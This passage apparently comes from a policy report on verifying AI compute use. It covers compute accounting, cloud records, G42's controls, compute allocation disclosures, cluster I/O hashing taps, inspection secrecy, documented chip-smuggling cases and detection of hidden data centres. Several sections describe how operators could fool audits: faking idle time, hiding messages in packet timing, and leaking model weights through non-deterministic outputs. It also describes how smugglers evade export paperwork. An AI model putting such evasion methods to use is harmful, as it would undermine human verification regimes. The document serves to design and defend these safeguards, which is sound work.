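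The unexplained hours equal about 970 chips working all month. At half their peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.5×10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is two and a half times the model treaty's limit on training but only 1/200 of the operations used to train Grok 4. The 10% gap would therefore be serious under the treaty but trivial under a rule that limited only training runs as large as Grok 4's.

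The other entries need checking too. Idle time is the easiest to fake, because an idle chip produces nothing for an auditor to examine and the site's electricity use is too crude a measure to confirm that the chip was idle.

An honest operator's records can also fail to account for all the work its chips did. To save memory during training, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5×10<sup>25</sup>. An auditor using the declared figure would find a third of the chips' work unexplained. A dishonest operator could falsely blame recalculation for the same gap. Scher and Thiergart rate compute accounting as moderately feasible and think it would take less than a year to develop. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists compute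 allocation among the things governments could verify now or soon.

Regulators could reduce the confusion by specifying what to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguous accounting creates loopholes in laws that apply above a compute threshold. They want standards that are hard to game, work the same way across companies and countries, and don't discourage companies from reducing risks. A limit that counted safety tests as training, for example, would give developers a reason to test less.

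### What a cloud provider already knows

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has records of its own. It knows which chips it gave the customer, for how long and at what price, and it may also measure how hard they worked. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using these records to calculate each customer's total computing:

operations = peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

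A customer that ran 500 H100s for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 3.1×10<sup>24</sup> operations. A provider that could not measure the speed would have to assume one, and if the true speed were 60% of peak, the total would be 4.6×10<sup>24</sup>. The provider would compare the hours with its bills and send results to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year. The bills are a useful check because providers want to be paid, but they would omit hours that a provider gave away or charged for in some other way.

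The proposal predates the November rule, which limits how much computing power Chinese customers can access at one time. A customer with 700 H100s would be under that limit but could still perform about 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year at half speed. An audit of total use would give BIS information that the rule's threshold does not.

Providers know much less about the purpose of the work, though the chips' behaviour gives some clues. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes an AI inspector that two other researchers built with Anthropic's Claude. The inspector used readings such as power use, memory and temperature to classify jobs as training or inference and to estimate the size of the model. Cankaya says that making such inspectors hard to fool is still an unsolved problem.

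A customer might also split a large job into small ones to avoid a rule, a practice researchers call compute structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derive a possible way to detect this, using realistic assumptions about what providers can see. Detection is harder if the customer uses several providers, so *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests that providers share warnings, as banks do about fraud.

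The same paper considers checking whether a customer's computing use fits its business. A small biology laboratory that suddenly rented thousands of chips would be worth questioning. The paper rates this check as having low effectiveness because a determined buyer can set up a front company with a plausible business. It also notes that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute, in which case adding up chip-hours would not expose them.

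### G42's arrangement in the Emirates

The best-known attempt to build such controls into a foreign cloud company is at G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates, whose cloud division is Core42. To get advanced American chips, G42 had to convince the US government that the chips would not end up serving China. It cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 and built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment.

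*Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, recommends controls for such an arrangement. The operator should secure the building and network, screen its staff and check who owns it. It should identify customers and approve them for individual projects rather than give them general access. It should also track chips by serial number and have an outside body monitor compliance continuously. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), G42 keeps its computing equipment physically separate from systems such as cooling and security cameras, so that attackers cannot use those systems to reach the servers.

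These controls deal mostly with who gets access. In February 2026 G42 announced that it "intends" to record what the chips do as well, using cryptographic methods to track computing down to the level of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* describes a planned shared display of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress before the system was built that the voluntary pilot could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access.

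Consultants at Alvarez & Marsal call G42's environment operational proof that controls and performance can go together. They disclose that they helped design and implement it while at another firm. They also recommend a permanent role for outside security consultants, a service their firm sells. Their evidence is that G42 produced good AI models under the controls. This suggests that the controls did not cripple G42's work, but does not show that they would catch a customer lying about a project. The consultants also concede that G42 and their other main example, a Saudi university, had unusual advantages, including backing from heads of state and individually negotiated licences.

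In July 2026 the United States let G42 and Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the company would keep its safeguards, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). The exemption ends in April 2027 unless the two become American companies or win renewed approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found export-control experts unsure what becoming American would involve. The deadline lets Washington keep leverage over G42 that it would otherwise lose by dropping licences, since an operator that needs its access renewed has a reason to keep its records in order.

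### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, proposed that the leading AI companies regularly publish detailed figures on how they allocate their computing and let outside auditors check them. The group calls this verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD. Its immediate purpose is to let companies prove that they are slowing down research that makes AI more capable.

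Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with a log of every job. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. The other details depend on the work:

| Work | Who the log names | What else it records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The member of staff responsible | Code, data, and links to other jobs and AI agents involved |
| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, amount of text, and whether the company trains on the exchange |
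| Using models inside the company | The access key | Model, amount of text, and links to research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The member of staff responsible | Model, amount of text, and a link to the work it monitors |

The links matter because an AI agent can start dozens of experiments by itself. An auditor who saw only a conversation with the agent might miss most of the computing that followed. The company would also keep transcripts, except where it has promised not to retain the text.

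Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion rates, since a bad rate could hide work. For example, H100-equivalents ignore memory, so a company could understate its research by running it on H200s, which have more memory than H100s.

The company then uses AI and human reviewers to separate capability work from everything else. Dean and Larsen define capability work as anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. It covers training, experiments on algorithms, preparing data and using models to support any of these. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw. For instance, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful.

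In Dean and Larsen's example of a finished disclosure, 64% goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 7% to idle chips, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 4% to research with little effect on capabilities. The remaining 2% goes to serving customers whose exchanges the company then trains on. Dean and Larsen also count this as capability work, which brings the capability total to 66%.

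They suggest publishing these figures every two weeks, along with the methods, the estimated error and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. The company would choose the projects at random, giving larger ones a greater chance of selection. If capability work made up 10% of the computing labelled as something else, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If it made up only 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but 84% over three. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

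An outside auditor would check each disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal consequences, so companies would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and could later include them in their financial filings. The threat of liability might be the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives a chief executive a reason to find out whether the numbers are true.

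Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their proposed system is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%. Nobody has measured the error of a working system.

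The group suggests the 15% figure as a cap. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. The estimate assumes that companies adopt the cap about six weeks after the proposal came out and obey it. It also depends on how much progress slows when researchers have less computing, since they might respond by choosing their experiments more carefully. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. They think a one-year delay would probably be too short to prevent disaster by itself, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable.

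Lifland argues that capping research works better than only delaying large training runs. If researchers kept improving their algorithms during a delay, the improvements would accumulate and could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumed. A cap on research needs more auditing than a limit on training because it also covers small experiments.

### Recording what enters and leaves

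A company can falsify its logs. To detect this, an auditor needs evidence that the company cannot alter later. One place to collect it is the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for checking that registered capacity is used as authorised. Their paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes placing taps on every cable into and out of a data centre. The taps calculate a hash of the traffic, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.

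The auditor receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Months later, the auditor can pick some hashes and demand the traffic they were computed from. The operator sends it to a secure facility, where computers check that it matches the hashes and repeat the declared work to see whether they get the same results. To hide a secret job behind an invented customer conversation, the operator would need traffic that matched a hash the auditor already held.

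The operator might also try to hide messages in ordinary traffic, for example in the timing of data packets or in unused header fields. To prevent this, the device releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. A simple glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends the auditor, so the operator can check that only hashes leave. Neither side has to trust a chip supplied by the other.

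The taps aim to keep the results of secret computing from leaving the cluster, which would make a secretly trained model much less useful. They do not stop the computing itself. Cankaya and colleagues found that a lot of information could still leak out through the answers that AI models give. Rerunning a model does not always produce exactly the same words, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can hide information in them. They estimate that this leak could carry 40 megabits a second from a cluster of 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity, enough for a thief to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days.

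Making the answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. The paper notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does this for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. Operators could also bypass the taps using radio signals or power lines, so the design needs guards and sensors, which the paper leaves to others.

Nobody had built the device when the paper came out. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of a typical data-centre link's capacity. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packets at full speed, and the paper estimates that a small team would need a few months to produce a demonstration. Data centres that only train models would be harder to cover, because the taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or copy very large flows of data within it.

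### Checking a rival government

Cankaya's *System Overview*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes these taps in a complete design for rival states. It assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together while the government checking them tries to steal their secrets. Cankaya doubts that totals like those in the AI Futures Project's disclosures would be enough here. A government could report the right share of training and still train a forbidden model.

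In Cankaya's design, the operator gives the auditor a list of what each group of hashes represents, such as a customer's answer or a file download. The auditor picks hashes at random. The operator then takes the data behind them into a sealed room in its own data centre, where at least three computers rerun the work. One belongs to the operator's side, one to the auditor's and one to a third party. The computers release a result only if they all agree, and if they find no problem, the result might contain only the hashes the auditor chose.

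The number of checks needed depends on how much cheating the parties will tolerate. If auditors test 3,000 records and find no false ones, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% are false. As with missing chips, this number hardly depends on the total number of records. But if each record represented the same amount of work, 0.1% of the records from a million chips would cover the work of 1,000 chips.

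Random checks of the list cannot find work that the operator never put on it. Cankaya therefore wants to calculate how busy the declared work should have kept the chips and compare this with what they produced. This is compute accounting with better evidence, though the draft gives few details and depends on results that other researchers have yet to produce. Auditors could also order a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, to fill its memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it. Quick enough answers would show that the memory had no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory would take tens of minutes, and the slower drives would take hours.

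The design as a whole is less mature than some of its parts. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, already uses 60 devices to capture and time-stamp trading traffic. But Cankaya knows of no one who has built the packet-cleaning device in the fixed circuits that a treaty would probably need, or shown that a memory test can tell one server from its neighbour. The system is meant to cost under 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

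The draft also leaves open the political problem of how auditors should respond when a hash fails to match, which could mean cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every mismatch as a breach, but accepting every excuse would make cheating safe. Both sides would need to run the system long enough to learn its normal error rate before anyone could rely on it.

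### The cost in secrets

A country might refuse inspection even if the system worked perfectly. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, opens with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might spy while on site. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

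The article argues that any check that provides more assurance about AI may also expose valuable information. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models. Missile silos pose less of a problem because they have only one purpose. A cluster is more like a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The same cluster can serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon.

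Summary figures can also reveal sensitive information. Fortnightly disclosures would show competitors when a company moved its chips from serving customers to research, perhaps before a major new model. The hashes reveal no content, but if each covers a fixed amount of traffic, their number would show how busy a site was. An adversary could combine this information with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. It could also keep the data and analyse them again in five years with better AI.

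The article proposes a requirement it calls filterability. The system should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. According to the article, whether this is possible against a hostile state remains conjecture.

Cankaya's design largely meets the requirement. The data stay in the operator's building, and the operator sees a copy of everything that leaves. A nuclear arms-control system called CIVET is a precedent. It analyses readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed. But the sealed room would still contain the rival's computer alongside customers' messages and perhaps a company's best model. Even a few leaked bits could matter, and a computer could leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties would have to limit how many disagreements they allow.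 The room might need only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Cryptography may eventually allow these checks without a rival's computer on site. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single older Nvidia chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a medium-sized model over about 2,000 tokens. That is far too slow for checking everything, but it might be fast enough for small samples.

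Storing the data is a separate difficulty, because the operator has to keep the original traffic, or be able to reproduce it exactly, for as long as auditors may ask for it. Many business customers have contracts that forbid the AI company to keep their text, and a large archive of private conversations would attract thieves. Cankaya sees an advantage in old records, because auditors could search them again with better software and catch a cheat who had fooled the earlier version. But the archive also gives the inspected country reason to worry about what a future auditor might be allowed to ask.

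The parties would also have to agree how many records the auditors may open, since each additional test exposes more private data to a rival's machine. Statisticians can calculate how likely a given number of tests is to detect unauthorised use, but governments would have to agree on the number. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach such an agreement in the 1963 talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

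## Have chips been moved out of declared places, and how was it discovered?

Smugglers have been moving American AI chips to China for years. Because most of the checks described so far are proposals or small trials, these cases are the best evidence on whether chips can leave their declared places unnoticed. No register covered the smuggled chips, but each had a maker and a first buyer, and often a written promise not to divert it.

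### How many chips reached China

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. The estimate comes from a model of two kinds of smuggling. Some smugglers use shell companies to buy small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. Others set up a working cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of the stock to China. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much they buy, so the researchers chose a plausible range for each unknown, drew values at random and repeated the calculation many times. Ninety percent of the results fell between about 20,000 and 800,000 chips.

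A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power diverted to China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. A register that relied on sales records would have the wrong owner and address for all of those chips.

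Epoch AI combined the results of two methods to reach the figure. The first starts with the diversion cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides it by the share of smuggling it thinks is detected. If 150,000 of the reported chips really reached China, for example, the true total would be under 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's middle guess is about 25%, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The first method gives about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

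The two results are reasonably close, but the seller figures largely follow CNAS's assumptions. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also builds on CNAS's work, so the agreement between the three groups is weaker support than it looks. The alleged Supermicro scheme, with its dummy servers, and a suspected diversion by the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the reported chips. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a legitimate warehouse, the reported total would fall by about 40%.

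### The routes that C4ADS mapped

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, studied how the chips travel. Its September 2026 report combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers (C4ADS, 2026).

The first route is through universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, often as one item in a large contract covering many products. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a state institute that bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. It also describes a tender from Shanghai Maritime University that had not yet led to a contract, so it is evidence of demand, not delivery.

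Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analysed over 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that many openly named restricted Nvidia chips. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US export blacklist, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*, citing a Reuters investigation. These records identify the buyer and the seller but contain little information about how the chips entered the country.

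The second route runs through other Asian countries. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where chip-testing plants provide a plausible reason for the shipments. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before new American controls. Some shipping records had no weight or freight cost, or gave suspiciously round values.

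Those 50 shipments were worth about 0.5 per cent as much as the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in documents, so the study is more useful for identifying routes than for measuring volume. The third route, opaque ownership, could involve far more chips. C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

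### A rack in Shanghai

The Yangtze River Delta Project is a data centre complex in Shanghai, designed for up to 800,000 servers according to local media. In November 2026 Chinese regulators received documents about a loan of 96 million yuan (roughly $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank to the company Shanghai Shuoyao. The collateral included a server rack at the site, and the documents gave its serial number.

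Bloomberg reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, according to their story in The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The number belonged to a rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, a GB300 NVL72 with 72 Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips have always been illegal to ship to China without an American licence. Gigabyte declined to tell the reporters who had bought the rack.

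Bloomberg published the story on 27 November. Three days later, as its shares fell, Gigabyte announced that it had traced the servers' serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, a company spokesman says the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that Gigabyte did not know how it got there. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing that they will not divert servers. The company believed it had since sent the same customer more small shipments. No American officials or Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

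The loan documents record what the borrower and the bank declared, and no outsider has reported seeing the rack. People can copy serial numbers onto other machines, as the Supermicro smugglers did. But the bank lent money against the rack, and Gigabyte treated the match as real, so the rack is probably there.

Other companies at the site made similar disclosures. Shanghai Kezhan described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers. Reporters could tell from the model names that Gigabyte had probably made these servers, but they could not trace individual machines.

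Kezhan had also received an $11 million shipment in May 2025, flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the cases that hold parts of a storage server, but listed the product code for computing servers. The shipment contained about 42 units at $264,108 each, far too much for a case but about right for a server with Hopper chips.

Chinese central-bank records show a larger stock of up to 764 AI servers and modules, many at the same site, that companies used to raise money, according to *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The records do not establish whether these machines contained banned chips or when they arrived. Borrowers may have described their hardware so openly because selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes.

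The trace depended on a serial number, which the new monthly reports to BIS do not have to include. But if the November rule had been in force, BIS would probably have learned the Malaysian customer's name from a licence application before the rack shipped.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the Yangtze River Delta Project, presenting it as its largest data centre without naming the country. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and calls the relationship ordinary business.

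These links do not show that Megaspeed moved the rack. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site, and Gigabyte will not say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary bought Nvidia hardware from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit, but the customer Gigabyte traced was Malaysian. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025, before the rack shipped.

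Comparing Megaspeed's imports with the chips found at its sites, as in the balance test, shows a separate discrepancy. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips up to November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Under Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of them could have been diverted.

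According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), American officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025, the month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The department did not say that a diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. One of the seven belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies diverting chips and plans to challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

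Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local unit. On 18 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips and would need shipping manifests before it could act, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Gigabyte's announcement twelve days later gave Malaysian investigators a specific sale to ask about. If the rack left Malaysia in late 2025 or afterwards, the exporter should have had a Malaysian permit, so the ministry can check whether anyone applied for one.

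### How the shipments came to light

The table compares two Shanghai shipments with two American prosecutions. The third column gives the time from the shipment to the first public account. That is the longest the movement could have gone unnoticed, and investigators may have known about it sooner.

| Case | What moved | Time until public | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabyte rack | 72 Blackwell chips | About a year | Serial number in loan documents |
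| Kezhan air cargo | About 42 units worth $11 million, probably servers | 18 months | Customs price and code that did not fit the description |
| Supermicro | At least $510 million of servers in April and May 2025 | About 10 months | Large orders that the compliance team put on hold |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s, from October 2024 | About a year | False customer named to the seller |

Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, bought his first 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight H100s, from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American customer, according to The Wire China, but the buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina the next month and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so the false claim let Hsu obtain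 the chips without applying to BIS for one.

Private messages can also expose a scheme. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which a marketing executive allegedly texted his business partner about such a deal in March 2024. Informants may matter more than the table shows, since investigators often don't disclose who first alerted them.

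Identifiers and shipping papers were useful after the goods had moved. Once the story was public, Gigabyte needed only three days to match the Shanghai serial numbers to a customer. But in none of the four cases do records seem to have alerted anyone while the goods were moving. The Kezhan customs document contained an obvious contradiction, and the cargo still arrived. Gigabyte knew which customer had bought the rack, and a Chinese bank knew that it was in Shanghai, but nobody compared the two records until journalists did.

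In the Megaspeed investigation, officials noticed that the company was importing more chips than its known data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Comparing imports with capacity can therefore raise suspicion without serial numbers, though many of the chips may already be gone by then. To catch a shipment in progress, someone would have to record each transfer and promptly compare it with what the buyer reports receiving.

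### Nvidia's denials

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). He also said Nvidia's newest racks were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about two metres tall and can weigh over 1,500 kilograms.

Prosecutors say smugglers sent $510 million of servers to China in April and May 2025, and the Kezhan cargo landed in Shanghai that May. The Commerce Department had been asking Nvidia about diverted chips since late 2024. The size of a rack does little to prevent smuggling, because freight companies carry heavier machines across borders every day. A smuggler mainly has to get the rack past people who check paperwork.

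Huang's position changed on 1 December 2026, when he testified behind closed doors to leaders of two House committees, but lawmakers' accounts differ on how far. *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that several lawmakers said he had admitted that Nvidia's chips were smuggled, without naming Megaspeed. In *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (WXXI News, 2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang accepted that some American AI chips had been diverted but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. The committees plan to release a transcript, which should show what he said.

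Two days later, at a public Senate hearing, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). His statement could be true even if smugglers obtained every chip in Epoch AI's estimate, because it concerns what Nvidia believed when it sold them. A register that relied on a chipmaker's opinion of its customers could miss smuggled chips for the same reason.

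### The cases nobody found

The known cases are a biased sample of smuggling because they leave out shipments that stayed hidden, which may be the largest or the best run. All four shipments in the table were discovered within 18 months, but this doesn't show that smuggling is usually discovered within a year or two.

Which cases come to light also depends on press attention. Journalists searched Shanghai loan records after reports of an affair between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, and few other Chinese data centres have been examined as closely. The journalists could trace the Gigabyte rack because a bank had recorded its serial number. A company that bought the same rack with its own money might have left no public document.

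The sample can also overstate the amount of smuggling. Many of the allegations are unproven, and the same chips may be counted twice, in an investigation of the seller and in one of the Chinese market. Epoch AI corrects for false allegations, but its correction for undetected smuggling is much larger and based on weaker evidence.

Commercial smugglers are easier to find than a government hiding its own chips would be, because they have to advertise to find buyers, and their customers publish tenders and pledge the hardware as collateral for loans. A state that wanted to keep a training cluster off a treaty register could avoid doing any of this.

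## Could a hidden cluster, or work spread over many sites, escape notice?

A government that hid its own cluster could avoid the paperwork that exposed the smugglers, but it would still need electricity, cooling, a building and staff. How easily other governments could notice these depends mostly on the cluster's size.

### A megawatt for 750 chips

An H100 draws 700 watts at full load, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150. The midpoint, 140 megawatts, works out to 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

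On that basis, the 758 H100s that reach the US threshold for remote access draw about 1.1 megawatts. It takes 334 of the newer B200 chips to reach the same threshold, and these fill 42 servers of about 14 kilowatts each, or about 0.6 megawatts before cooling.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well each detection method works as clusters shrink, and found that satellite images are reliable only for sites above about 10 megawatts. One piece of evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images.

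The size of cluster that can be hidden is limited mainly by its cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled machinery, often with tall cooling towers beside it. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one at such a small building would stand out. A cluster of 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

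Because chips keep becoming more efficient, in two years a 10-megawatt building will hold about twice as much computing power as it does now, and it will look the same from above.

### What satellites miss above the limit

An image of a large building does not show what the building is for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, the largest at 500 megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need less than a third as much power as the largest mine. Infrared images can reveal heat that a roof conceals, and the commercial satellite HotSat-2 takes them day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines also give off heat, so someone usually has to visit a building to find out what it is for.

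Tracking data centres that are already known is much easier. To catalogue the largest AI sites, Epoch AI finds candidates in public sources and checks them against permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the catalogue covers about 15% of the world's AI chips. The other 85% are not hidden, since the catalogue was never meant to include small sites. But a government looking for a secret site has no public list of candidates to start from.

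### Electricity, equipment and plans

A data centre uses a large, steady amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A power company could therefore look for data centres by searching its records for flat loads. A search for flat loads of around 10 megawatts would also bring up smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and universities. At 0.1 megawatts, enough for fewer than 100 H100s, the site would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

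This search needs the power company's help. A foreign government would not get that help if the state that owned the cluster also controlled the grid. It could still look for transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellite images would show the digging. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every site with unusually high consumption, including all aluminium smelters, in case someone has converted one into a data centre. A state could also generate its own power for the cluster. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

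Purchases can reveal a site before it opens. Large clusters need industrial chillers, transformers and many network switches (292 in one reference design for 8,192 chips). The sellers of this equipment could tell investigators who bought it, but they also supply ordinary data centres, so an order is only a lead. Chip sales records are more useful. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million with no known owner. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

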